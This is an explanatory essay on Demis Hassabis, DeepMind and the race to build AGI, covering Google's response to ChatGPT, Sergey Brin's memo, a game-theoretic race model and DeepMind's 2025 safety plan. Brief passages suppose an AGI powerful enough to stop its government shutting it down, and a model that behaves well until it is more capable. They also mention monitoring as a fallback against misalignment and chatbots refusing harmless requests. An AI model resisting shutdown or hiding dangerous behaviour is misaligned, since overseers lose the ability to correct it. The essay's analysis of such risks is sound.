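The sale to Google is a much better candidate. Altman's argument in 2015 was about Google, which had vast amounts of data, money and computing power, and not about a start-up in London. An independent DeepMind would have looked less threatening, though with less computing power it would also have been less likely to make progress. Somebody would probably have founded a second AGI lab eventually. But it is fair to say that by selling to Google to speed up his own project, Hassabis also helped to create its most important competitor.

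Around 2019, over dinner in Silicon Valley, an OpenAI executive proposed that if either OpenAI or DeepMind came close to AGI, it should tell the other, and the two teams should then work together. People familiar with the proposal say that OpenAI wanted to make sure neither lab cut corners on safety. Hassabis declined, and DeepMind continued on its own.

He could have had good reasons. Neither lab could easily have checked whether the other was being honest about its progress, and "close to AGI" is vague enough to argue about for years. Google would also have had to let its most advanced research group share secrets with a competitor, which DeepMind had no legal power to do alone in 2019.

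Still, the proposal was close to Hassabis's own plan for the last stage. Two labs that stop competing near the end have much less reason to rush, and each would have brought experts who knew the other's kind of system well. A merger at that point would have served the aim of having one careful project finish building AGI, but not the aim of having DeepMind be that project. People who know Hassabis say he believes he is the scientist best placed to develop AI safely, which suggests the second aim. He may hold that belief sincerely and be right.

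### Would one project have been safer?

The case for a single project is strongest if the main danger is haste. A lab with no competitors can spend an extra two months, or even a year, on a test and lose only time. It can also keep dangerous methods secret more easily than six labs can, and a government would have only one lab to inspect.

A lab with no competitors is also harder to correct when it is wrong. Today, if a company claims that its model is safe, researchers who have built similar models elsewhere are well placed to question the claim. Employees who object to how their lab behaves can go to work for another one. A single lab could invite outside scientists in, as Hassabis intended, but they would be examining a system unlike any they had worked on and would rely on its builders to explain it.

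DeepMind misjudged scale in about 2019, and its competitors proved it wrong. If a single project had been building AGI and made that mistake, it would have got there later, which isn't so bad if you think the world needs the time. But that project could just as easily have been wrong about whether its system was safe to release, and nobody could have corrected it before the release.

The history of nuclear weapons gives this worry some support. The United States dropped the only atomic bombs used in war while no other country had them, a reminder that a monopoly on a powerful technology can be dangerous even without a race. The comparison only partly applies to laboratories, since a lab has no army and its government can shut it down, at least until its AGI is powerful enough to prevent that. The balance between nuclear powers also depends on each side being able to retaliate, but a second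 AI lab gives no protection against an accident at the first and adds another place where one could happen.

DeepMind's founders were looking for a better way to govern the single lab, but OpenAI's experience suggests that this is harder than it looks. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, which had full legal control, dismissed Altman as chief executive. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within a week. The directors had the kind of authority that DeepMind had spent years asking for, but they could not use it against the staff. A DeepMind board that ordered a year's pause might have met the same resistance. It might have done better with Hassabis on its side, but then safety would again have depended mainly on him.

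The idea's most serious weakness is that it only works if everyone else agrees to stay out. People will hold back from building something this powerful only if they trust whoever is building it. An outside board with published powers, or a structure that Google could not overrule, might have earned DeepMind some of that trust. DeepMind asked for some of these things but got a secret board that met once, then one made up mostly of Google executives. It was very hard for outsiders to tell whether DeepMind was a careful project on behalf of humanity or a way for Google to get AGI first.

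DeepMind's rivals used the same reasoning to build their own laboratories. The people who founded OpenAI also thought that AGI was too dangerous to leave to the wrong organisation and that theirs was the right one. Any group of researchers that is confident enough can argue this way, and each new lab gives the next group another competitor to worry about. The argument for having one project therefore doesn't show whose project it should be. Someone with authority over all the candidates would have to choose one or set up a joint international laboratory, an idea that Hassabis later took up.

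By April 2026 he was saying "We're only one actor in this now," in a conversation that Fortune (2026) reported, and he counted five or six other leaders as well as the Chinese labs. He still spoke of getting AGI "safely over the line for humanity", and he wanted more international cooperation on safety, though he thought current geopolitics made it very hard.

Accounts differ on when the single project stopped being realistic. Rosa Del Mar (2026), a machine-made summary of a Mallaby interview and so a weak source, reports him as saying that the idea became implausible once OpenAI existed, in 2015. The description of his Hidden Forces interview says the last hopes ended with the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. These accounts can both be right. DeepMind was no longer alone after 2015, but Hassabis told his staff that DeepMind's technology was superior, and a lab that is far enough ahead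 can still hope to finish without being hurried. That hope became much harder to hold after ChatGPT's release.

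## What did ChatGPT change at Google?

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google already had a chatbot that could rival it but had chosen not to release it to the public. DeepMind had built another. Three years later, Hassabis ran the lab that supplied the AI for most of Google's main products and was telling interviewers that he would have preferred a slower, more scientific route to AGI.

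### The chatbots Google kept back

The main idea behind ChatGPT came from Google. In 2017 its researchers published the transformer, a type of neural network that processes text by calculating how relevant each word is to every other. Earlier language networks processed words one at a time, but a transformer can process a whole training passage at once, so engineers can spread the work across thousands of chips and train much larger models on much more text. Google let anyone use the design, which was normal in a field where publishing helps to attract researchers. OpenAI built its GPT models on it.

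Google's chatbot was called LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications. It became famous in the summer of 2022, when a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed that it was sentient. Few people outside the company could try it. DeepMind had a chatbot called Sparrow. In an interview that TIME published in January 2023, Hassabis said the lab was considering releasing it to selected testers in a "private beta" in 2023. DeepMind was holding Sparrow back to work on features that ChatGPT lacked, such as citing sources.

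ChatGPT was already a sensation by December 2022. That month, Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI work, told staff that the company had to move "conservatively" because of its size and the "reputational risk", according to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*. They worried that a chatbot's mistakes would make people trust Google's other products less. Gizmodo noted that a small start-up did not have this problem.

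Google also had a financial reason to wait. Advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue, and people who get a complete answer from a chatbot have little reason to click on an advertisement beside a list of links. In The New York Times that December, Grant and Metz quoted a former Google employee who called this a "business model issue".

This makes Google's restraint weaker evidence of concern for safety, because a company afraid of losing clicks would have kept LaMDA in the lab, just as one afraid of misleading the public would have. Hassabis has since suggested a more innocent reason as well, which is that the people who build these systems are so aware of their flaws that they failed to see how useful others would find them anyway.

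### The code red

Google's management soon declared a "code red", which Grant and Metz compared to pulling the fire alarm. Less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, a panel of senior executives met to review Google's planned AI products. Pichai invited Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, to several meetings about the company's AI strategy. He also reassigned staff from research, Trust and Safety (the teams that deal with harmful uses of Google's products) and other departments to help develop and release new AI products before the company's conference in May.

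By January 2023, Google planned to unveil more than 20 products that year, along with a version of its search engine with chatbot features. A New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald described an internal slide presentation that set different safety standards for different products. For the search chatbot, Google's priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For the other products, it accepted a "lower bar" and would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. For example, it planned to block certain words, which would stop some abuse but miss hateful sentences that use polite language.

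The bar for release was lower than the one for search, though it may not have been lower than the one Google had used before. No developer could have prevented every bad answer in 2023. Still, Google's models had the same flaws in January as in October, when the company was content to leave them in the lab. The main change was the competition, so this is a fairly clear example of race dynamics.

Google announced Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, in February 2023. An advertisement for it contained a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet's shares fell sharply. Pichai and Dean had warned their staff about this kind of mistake two months earlier. At a company meeting on 2 March, employees questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, about Google's plans after a demonstration that Mollman (2023) called "demoralizing". Google opened Bard to users in the United States and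 Britain later that month.

### Why Google merged its two labs

Google then merged Google Brain and DeepMind in April. Hassabis told Fortune that running two groups had become complicated and that even Google did not have enough computing power for two frontier projects.

DeepMind's own research helps to explain why. In early 2022 it published a study known as Chinchilla, which showed that developers had been training their models inefficiently. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly

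C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training text. Most developers had spent extra computing on a bigger N. DeepMind found that N and D should grow together, each in proportion to the square root of C. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, for about the same computing, and it performed better.

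Suppose Google has enough computing power to train a model of 100 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens. If it splits that power equally between Brain and DeepMind, each lab could train a model of about 71 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 30% less of each. A competitor that used the same total computing power on a single model would probably build a better one than either lab.

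In their announcement, *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the new unit would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". They also promised that it would build systems "more safely and responsibly", but did not explain what would happen if speed and safety conflicted. Dean became Google's chief scientist, and his first big project with Hassabis was a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text and became Gemini. Work on subjects such as quantum computing and algorithms stayed in a separate division, Google Research.

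The merger changed Hassabis's job a great deal. In a documentary released in 2024, he praised the sale to Google because it had let DeepMind stay in London, avoid making products and do pure research. After the merger, Pichai wanted the lab's research to power Google's next products, and the lab's largest project was a direct response to a competitor's.

### Gemini's slow recovery

Google released the first Gemini models in December 2023, a year after ChatGPT, and renamed its chatbot Bard after them two months later. The chatbot soon embarrassed the company by drawing Nazi soldiers as Black, because Google had tuned it to show a wide range of people without accounting for cases where that would be historically inaccurate. Google stopped it from generating pictures of people while engineers worked on a fix.

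Hassabis told Fortune that to catch up, Google had to rebuild much of its internal infrastructure so that each new model could quickly reach Search, YouTube and Chrome. He thinks this took a year to 18 months. He calls Google DeepMind the company's "engine room" and says he is very proud of creating a "shipping culture", by which he means taking calculated risks and releasing things fast.

The results came in 2025. Nano Banana, an image editor released that August, brought 13 million new users to the Gemini app in four days in September. Gemini 3 followed in November and was good enough to worry OpenAI. In early December, Sam Altman declared a code red of his own (Goldman, 2025). He told staff that OpenAI would release a model the following week that beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, but conceded that ChatGPT still needed major improvements. Google's recovery thus intensified the race, though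 Google had setbacks again in 2026.

In January 2023 Hassabis told TIME that he "would advocate not moving fast and breaking things", a reference to an old Facebook motto. Three years later he was proud of shipping fast and wanted "even faster velocity". He would say that DeepMind does so carefully, and he told Fortune that he hoped the company was getting the balance right. A lab can move fast without breaking things, but in 2023 he advised competitors to be more cautious, and by 2026 his own lab was setting a pace that they had to match.

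### The end of open publication

Google's researchers had long published their best ideas, and competition made that harder to justify. Before DeepMind published its Chinchilla paper, its internal ethics board discussed whether publishing would be wrong, because less scrupulous companies could use the method to build more powerful systems without proper safeguards. DeepMind published the paper partly because, as Hassabis told TIME, "we weren't the only people to know" about the effect it described.

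In the same interview he complained about "freeloaders", including nation states, who read other people's research without contributing any. He suggested that AI companies might soon have to stop publishing their findings openly. By January 2026 there was so much commercial pressure that companies could no longer share some of their work as openly, Hassabis told Albergotti (2026) in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He called this "a shame" but "understandable".

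A lab that fears misuse should withhold a cheap way to train a dangerous model but publish a better way to detect when a model is lying. A lab that fears its competitors might withhold both, along with a harmless technique that makes its chatbot cheaper to run. It is very hard for outsiders to tell whether a lab withheld a paper to prevent misuse or to protect its business.

Hassabis thinks secrecy also slows AI down, though Albergotti had heard from people at top labs that it makes little difference, because researchers carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Hassabis thinks a shortage of memory chips has an effect too. Companies also now have to divide their computers between training new models and serving the users of existing ones. Hassabis said "it may be a good thing that it's not as fast," since there was not much time before AGI to think through the consequences.

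The history of the transformer partly supports Hassabis. If Google had kept the design secret in 2017, OpenAI would probably have needed longer to build ChatGPT. But secrecy also makes it harder for researchers to check each other's work, and the slow and careful science he says he wants depends on that checking.

### The route Hassabis says he wanted

Hassabis told The Guardian in 2025 that, if he'd had his way, he would have left AI in the lab for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". In 2026 Cleo Abram, who makes explanatory videos about technology, raised this remark with him and asked what had been gained and lost in the change after ChatGPT.

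He answered that in his ideal world, the best scientists would work together on the last stages of AGI in something like CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries fund jointly. They would make sure they understood each step before taking the next, which might take "a decade or even two decades longer".

Hassabis attributes the failure of this plan to the surprising success of language models, not to anyone's bad intentions. Researchers had thought that handling concepts and abstractions might need up to three more breakthroughs, but transformers with some reinforcement learning were enough. OpenAI then made its system bigger and released it as a kind of research experiment, without expecting it to go viral. He gives the company credit for that ("fair play to OpenAI"). He says the result is a "ferocious commercial pressure race that everyone's locked into", made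 worse by the rivalry between the United States and China.

He also told Abram that the race had real benefits. It speeds up progress, including on the good uses of AI. The public can use systems that are perhaps three to six months behind the best ones in the labs, so society can get used to AI in steps instead of meeting AGI all at once. Millions of users also find faults that no internal team would, however good its testing.

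The point about users is a problem for his own ideal. If developers cannot fully understand a system until millions of people have used it, scientists in a closed laboratory would miss some of its faults, even with another twenty years. But early release is a good way to find a chatbot's invented facts, because someone notices and complains, and a terrible way to find out that a model can help somebody make a biological weapon. A sensible version of the CERN plan would probably release the less dangerous systems and study the more dangerous ones in private. That would be slower than the current race but more open than keeping AI in the lab.

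### Brin's "final race to AGI"

Brin has spoken about the race very differently. By 2023 he was visiting Google's offices three or four times a week to work with its AI researchers, according to Fortune (2025). In late February 2025 he sent a memo to hundreds of Google DeepMind employees. The Verge printed it in full in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*.

"Competition has accelerated immensely and the final race to AGI is afoot," Brin wrote. He thought Google had what it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. He recommended working about 60 hours a week and coming into the office at least every weekday. He also wanted fewer reporting lines between countries, which was awkward for Google DeepMind because its headquarters is in London and its parent company is in California.

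He gave a technical reason for the hurry. He wrote that AGI would come "with takeoff, when the AI improves itself", probably with a lot of human help at first. He saw this recursive self-improvement as a way to win, so he considered coding the most important skill for Google's models and wanted researchers to use Google's own AI in their work.

Brin ended the memo by complaining that Google's products were "overrun with filters". He wrote that Google could not "keep building nanny products" and should trust its users. Some of those filters were annoying, and refusing harmless requests does not make a chatbot safer. But Brin did not say which filters he would keep, and a team under pressure to win a race might well remove too many.

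About two weeks before the memo, Hassabis told Axios at an international AI summit in Paris that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep it safe (*Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*, 2025). Hassabis ran the lab, and Brin's only formal role at Google by then was his seat on the board. But Brin and Page together control most of the shareholder votes at Alphabet, so employees had good reason to take Brin's memo seriously. The memo shows that some of the pressure to race came from inside Google, from a founder who seemed to find the prospect exciting, though it doesn't show that Hassabis agreed.

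### Was DeepMind drawn into the race?

Hassabis's account is right about the timing. Google and DeepMind both had chatbots before ChatGPT, but neither had offered one to the general public. The code red, Bard and the merger all followed within five months of ChatGPT's release. Google probably wouldn't have moved so quickly if ChatGPT had flopped.

The account is less convincing about what DeepMind was doing before ChatGPT. Hassabis told Abram that his lab and others had been "playing around" with language models. But Gopher, which DeepMind announced in December 2021, was a serious attempt to compete. It was much larger than GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model that had made OpenAI well known the year before. DeepMind then published Chinchilla, which showed other developers how to get better models from the same amount of computing. Hassabis's plan to test Sparrow with outside users is weaker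 evidence against his account, because he described it after ChatGPT came out and it may have been a reaction.

OpenAI pulled Google into a race to put chatbots in front of the public, but DeepMind had been in a separate race to build AGI since 2010, when its founders set out to be first. ChatGPT did not change that goal, which Hassabis repeated at Google's developer conference in May 2024, 9to5Google noted. ChatGPT gave DeepMind much more money and computing power to pursue it, but much less freedom over when to release its work.

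The CERN comparison also doesn't fit DeepMind's past very well. CERN belongs to its member states, while DeepMind was a private company that sold itself to a larger one, and Hassabis turned down OpenAI's proposal to join forces near the end. He may have come to prefer a joint project only after losing the chance to lead a single one. The preference could still be sincere, since many people would like the race less after experiencing it.

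It is harder to say whether Hassabis could have stayed out of the race after 2022. He could have refused to lead the merged lab, but Pichai would have found somebody else, perhaps somebody less worried about safety. Hassabis also argues that commercial success pays for work like AlphaFold, which Google can then give away. These are decent reasons for taking the job, but the head of every other frontier lab can give them too, so a race can continue even when most of the people running it say they would rather go slower.

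## Do they believe that the first to reach AGI wins?

How much a lab would lose by slowing down depends on what the first company to build AGI would gain, which might be a few good years of sales or a permanent lead. Google's leaders have said many times that they want to be ahead, but they have not always meant the same thing by it.

When Google DeepMind's leaders talk about being ahead, they sometimes mean a commercial lead, with the best models and the most customers for now, and sometimes a national lead, in which the United States and other democracies have more capable AI than China. The winner-take-all claim, that the leader would dominate permanently, is much stronger. A company could lead commercially for ten years without coming close to that.

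### The commercial lead

Hassabis sounds most confident when he talks about the market. In January 2026 he spoke at Davos with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, in a conversation that the World Economic Forum later published as a podcast. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, said that a year earlier Google DeepMind had seemed to be lagging behind OpenAI. Hassabis replied that he had always been "very confident" that Google would return to the top of the public leaderboards for AI models. He also mentioned the Gemini app's growing market share.

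The next month he told Fortune (2026) that Brin had been "in the weeds, programming" on recent projects, and that Page was getting involved too. In their August memos, Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work" and stay at the frontier, and Hassabis wrote that Google was the only company with the "full stack", from infrastructure and cloud computing to models and the apps that use them. Hassabis said Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here" and that he firmly believed it would.

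He was writing about Google "as a business", and executives say this kind of thing to staff whatever they privately expect. The memos are good evidence that Google wants to win customers, but they contain nothing about whether reaching AGI first would permanently decide the competition.

Recent commercial leads have not lasted. OpenAI's lead from ChatGPT had shrunk enough by late 2025 to alarm Altman, and by August 2026 Pichai was writing about "areas where we need to improve". This counts against winner-take-all at the present level of AI, but people who believe in winner-take-all usually expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, not from a better chatbot.

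### The national lead

In February 2025 Google rewrote the AI Principles it had published in 2018, dropping a promise not to build weapons. That promise was separate from the one Hassabis obtained in 2014, which covered only DeepMind's technology.

Google announced the change in a post, *Responsible AI*, that described a global competition for AI leadership. Google wrote, "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," and called on companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security", but it did not mention weapons. The new principles have three broad aims, which Google calls bold innovation, responsible development and collaborative progress. Google said it would judge each piece of work by whether the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks, and would stay consistent with widely accepted principles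 of international law and human rights.

If a defence ministry had asked Google in 2019 for software to choose targets for drones, an employee could have ended the discussion by pointing to the ban. Under the new principles, managers instead compare the benefits with the risks. They might still refuse, but outsiders would find it much harder to tell whether Google had kept to its principles.

The argument also has a gap. Google could try to keep democracies ahead in AI and still refuse to make weapons, as it had promised for seven years. "Democracies should lead" justifies dropping the ban only if democratic governments also need the best companies' help with defence, because their adversaries will get such help anyway.

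Hassabis made roughly that argument in April 2025, when TIME asked whether he had compromised on military work for the chance to build AGI. He said he had not, and that the world had become much more dangerous and nobody could still assume that democratic values would win. He considers capable models such as DeepSeek's or Meta's Llama a commodity because anyone can now download them. For custom work, he wanted Google to concentrate on fields where he thinks it is the best in the world, such as cyber defence and biosecurity. He called helping there a "moral duty" and "very important for the West".

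This is a decent case for working with governments, but not for the change Google made. Google could have permitted cyber defence and biosecurity, the easiest kinds of security work to justify, while keeping its ban on weapons. Google had removed a flat prohibition, so it is hard to agree with Hassabis, who told TIME that "nothing's changed about our principles", meaning that benefits still have to substantially outweigh harms. Google (2026) wrote in its responsibility report that the revised principles continued to guide its work.

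The point about downloadable models also weakens the case for a national lead. If anyone can use a model nearly as good as the best, Google achieves less by refusing a military customer, and democracies gain less by being slightly ahead.

In the same month as Google's post, Hassabis told Axios that rules for AI had to be international, because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". In the post, Google proposed cooperation among those who share democratic values, which leaves out China. Hassabis could consistently want both a lead for democracies and a deal with everybody. But a Chinese official might reasonably wonder whether such a deal would require China to accept second place.

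Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that China's technology was just months behind the United States', according to Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026). Amodei wanted to widen the gap. On stage with Hassabis, he compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He argued that without those sales, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and said he was very confident that the two of them could work something out.

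Even a lead of a few months has some value. If an American lab builds an AI that is unusually good at finding security holes in software, hospitals and banks might have three months to fix theirs before a hostile government has an equally good AI. After the repairs, most of the advantage would be gone. A short lead matters much more if the leader can use it to get further ahead.

### When a small lead becomes decisive

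Minton Beddoes asked Hassabis for the odds that AI systems would "close the loop" and improve themselves without human help, which she called the crux of the winner-takes-all view. The alternative, she said, was that AI would be a normal technology and followers could catch up.

He was sure that AI would not be a normal technology, but he called whether the loop would fully close "an unknown" and gave no odds. He thought it was possible, and that in some fields it might require AGI itself. He could "definitely" see self-improvement working in coding and mathematics, where a machine can quickly check whether an answer is right. In the natural sciences, checking an answer may require an experiment, and in robotics the hardware might limit the pace.

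In a hypothetical example, two labs each double the capability of their best system every four months, on some agreed measure, and one lab is three months ahead. The leader's system is 2^(3/4), or about 1.7, times as capable as its rival's. If nothing else changes, that ratio will be the same in five years.

Now the leader's AI takes over much of the research, and the leader's doubling time falls to two months while the rival's stays at four. The ratio between their capabilities then doubles every four months. After a year, the leader's system is more than 13 times as capable as the rival's.

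But the rival may not stay slow for a year. If it reaches the same point three months after the leader and speeds up in the same way, the ratio settles at 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, with a doubling time of two months. It would settle at 8 with a doubling time of one month, and at about 8,000 with a doubling time of one week. In a very fast takeoff, a three-month lead could therefore be overwhelming even if the rival speeds up just as the leader did.

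A high ratio doesn't guarantee permanent dominance. Engineers can take what they know to a rival, and spies can steal research. A company that wants to make money from its system has to let customers use it, and some of them may use it for their own AI research. A rival might also have more computers. To stay ahead for good, the leader would have to turn its temporary advantage into something others could not copy, or stop them from finishing their own systems. A company could hardly do either without a government's help, unless its AI was powerful enough to make governments irrelevant.

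The delays Hassabis listed are also only partly reassuring, because they would slow physics and medicine more than AI research, which consists largely of writing code, training a model and checking its score. AI could improve very fast while drug trials still took six years. Amodei named the obstacles that matter more for AI research, which are chips, chip factories and the time it takes to train a model. If these limit research enough, the leader's highly capable new AI researchers will spend much of their time waiting for computers.

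Hassabis became more willing to talk about a takeoff during 2026. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026), an online summary of another Davos interview and so a weak source, reports that he called talk of the singularity "very premature". The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself faster than people can understand or control. By May he was saying that we stood in its foothills, and in August Pichai repeated the phrase to Google's staff. Some of this was deliberately provocative, so his language probably changed more than his beliefs did.

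Hassabis does not describe a winner when he talks about the world after AGI. He told TIME that AI could make energy almost free, which would provide plenty of fresh water and even rocket fuel, and that people would then stop fighting over limited resources. His interviewer objected that somebody would still own the land and the asteroid mines. Hassabis agreed that people would probably still want power, and said they would have to deal with that through politics. That would be much harder if one company or country already had a decisive lead.

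His view is therefore weaker than "the first to reach AGI wins". He thinks Google can lead the market and that it is important for the West to stay strong. On permanent dominance, he accepts that self-improving AI might change the usual rules of competition, but he has not said how likely that is. Legg also leaves open how fast takeoff would be, and his remark about global competition was not about who should build superintelligence.

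### A model of the race

Believing that the first to reach AGI wins can lead labs to behave dangerously, even if the belief is wrong. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model, developed at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, to work out how dangerously they would behave.

In the model, several teams try to build the first AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

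A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If a team builds a safe AI, it gets 1 and each of the other teams gets 1 − e, where e is their enmity towards the winner. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The simplest version to work through is the one in which every team knows how capable the others are. If the leader's capability exceeds the runner-up's by Δ, the leader's safety level will be

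s = Δ / e

up to a maximum of 1. The reasoning is fairly short. The runner-up can draw level only by choosing a safety level of s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ to it, because that is the chance that its AI would be safe. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). The runner-up stops trying to overtake when these are equal, which happens when s = Δ / e.

If two labs have an enmity of 0.5 and one has a small lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The leader can't simply be more careful. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by choosing just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the runner-up, while losing would be worth only 0.25. The leader would respond by cutting its precautions, and this would continue until its safety level fell to 0.2, where the runner-up gets 0.1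 whether it wins or loses.

With a large lead of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.5 / 0.5, or 1, and there is no disaster. The runner-up would have to accept a 50% chance of disaster to catch up, which is no better for it than letting the leader win.

The close race is bad for both labs, worth only 0.2 to the leader and 0.1 to the runner-up. If both had taken full precautions, the same lab would have won, and the result would have been worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the runner-up. But if the leader takes full precautions, the runner-up can win by cutting its own to just under 0.9, which would be worth almost 0.9 to it. The labs would need an agreement and a way to check that neither was cheating. Armstrong and colleagues suggest such agreements, and also recommend merging teams and building trust.

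This explains how someone can want a careful lab to be far ahead and also fear a close race. Hassabis has held both views. He once hoped DeepMind would have enough of a lead to stop and examine its system near the end. At Davos he said that if different projects were racing each other, it would be "much harder" to make their systems technically safe.

But the model gives much less support to a lab that is trying to get ahead. It fixes each team's capability from the start, so no team can increase its lead by working harder. In reality, a lab that starts behind has to make the race closer before it can pull ahead. If OpenAI starts with a lead of 0.5 and Google cuts it to 0.1, the winner's safety level falls from 1 to 0.2, and it returns to 1 only if Google overtakes OpenAI and builds a lead of 0.5 itself. By this reasoning, Google's recovery in 2025 made the race more dangerous, and would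 make it safer only if Google went on to build a large lead over everyone else.

The model also doesn't show that the leader should be the lab with the best intentions. Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same values, and the team that is far ahead is careful because it can take precautions and still win. DeepMind's founders might be more cautious than their rivals, but showing that would take evidence about the people and the company.

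More competitors usually raise the risk of disaster, because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. If the teams' capabilities are spread at random between 0 and 1, and enmity is 0.5, the paper's formula gives an average chance of disaster of 42% with two teams and 67% with five. In this example, doubling enmity to 1 with only two teams raises the chance about as much as adding three teams, also to 67%.

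The paper's strangest result is that knowing more can make disaster more likely. With two teams, the same spread of capabilities and an enmity of 0.5 again, the chance of disaster is 42% if both teams know each other's capability and their own, but zero if they know neither. A team that knows the gap can work out exactly how much safety it has to give up to win. Without that knowledge, it has to guess. At full safety, a small cut slightly improves its chance of winning, but also makes the AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. With these numbers, the two effects cancel out.

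In 2013 the authors thought that real teams were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's labs can see each other's scores on public leaderboards, so they know quite well who is ahead, but not how far they are from AGI. Secrecy would not be an easy remedy because, as the authors note, it also makes trust between teams harder.

These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, but real precautions vary a great deal in how much they slow development. A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, objected that teams may need some safety for their systems to work at all. That is true of many ordinary faults, because nobody will pay for an agent that deletes their files. The objection offers less reassurance about a system that behaves well for customers and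 becomes dangerous only when it is much more capable, since a lab could win the race before anyone noticed the problem.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume, without trying to prove it, that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so their model is not evidence on whether the first to reach AGI wins. It does show why the belief is dangerous. The variable e, which they call "enmity", measures how much a team would lose if another team succeeded, whether because of hatred or for some other reason. If second place is nearly as good as first, e might be only 0.1, and then a lead of 0.1 is enough for full safety.

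When Brin tells hundreds of employees that the "final race to AGI" has begun, he gives them a reason to think second place would be a disaster for Google. Rivals who read the memo may conclude the same about their own companies. Hassabis said at Davos that nobody yet knows whether the self-improvement loop will close, which gives Google and its rivals less reason to cut their tests short.

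## Do they expect one AGI or many, and which would be safer?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes a disaster more likely. Whether this favours one AGI over many depends on whether "one AGI" means one project, one system or one controller. A project is an organisation that builds AGI, a system is an AGI that is running somewhere, and a controller is a person, company or state that decides what a system does.

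The numbers of AGI projects, systems and controllers can differ greatly. If one international laboratory built AGI and gave every country its own copy, there would be one project but about 200 systems and 200 controllers. If six companies each built an AGI and a government then took charge of them all, there would be six systems and one controller. The risk of an accident in a hurried laboratory depends mainly on the number of projects, while the risk of a dictatorship depends more on the number of controllers.

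### What Hassabis and Legg have said

Hassabis has talked mostly about projects to build AGI. On Google DeepMind's podcast in August 2024, he said he still thought a joint effort modelled on CERN was the best path for the final few years before AGI. He described the same ideal at Stanford in May 2026, in the conversation that McDowell published, but said companies and countries were now in a "double race".

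So he would prefer one project but expects several. Legg's remark in December 2025 about global competition is also consistent with several, though he didn't say there how many he would prefer. Brin cares more about being first, which wouldn't rule out other AGIs later. VentureBeat reported that when he joined Hassabis on stage at Google's developer conference in May 2025, he said, "We fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI."

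In the 2024 podcast, Hassabis said he did not want a single system for everyone. Countries would first cooperate to build AGI on provably safe designs, and different people and countries would then have their own versions. This is consistent with his wish for one project, because the many systems would come afterwards.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long research report with Legg as the last of 14 authors, considers how AI might develop from human level to superintelligence. It leaves open whether superintelligent machines would form huge collectives of nearly identical agents or a shifting market of very different specialists. This is a joint position, so it may not capture everything Legg thinks.

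Hassabis has been vaguer about who would control AGI. At Stanford he said he wanted its benefits to be shared widely, but people can benefit from AGI without having any control over it. A patient in Kenya could receive a free malaria drug designed by an AGI in California and still have no say in what that AGI does next.

### What DeepMind's 2025 safety plan leaves aside

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in April 2025, divides the severe risks of AGI into four areas. Misuse means that a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Misalignment means that the AI pursues something its developers did not want. Mistakes are harms that neither the person nor the AI intended. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, even when no single one is clearly at fault.

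The paper concentrates on technical measures against misuse and misalignment. A developer would try to prevent misuse by identifying its model's dangerous capabilities and keeping them from people likely to abuse them. It would guard against misalignment by training the model to behave well, then monitoring it and restricting what it can access in case the training failed.

A developer can do all this with its own system but can do little about other developers' systems. Suppose ten banks use AI agents to trade, and each agent passes its safety tests. When prices fall, all ten sell at once, which pushes prices down further and makes them sell more. Better tests of each agent alone might never reveal the problem. Most questions about one AGI or many belong to this structural category, which the paper names but leaves aside.

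### How a network could reach AGI first

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) addresses part of this problem. Its five authors all work at Google DeepMind but write as researchers. The paper ends with a call to other safety researchers and does not commit the company to anything.

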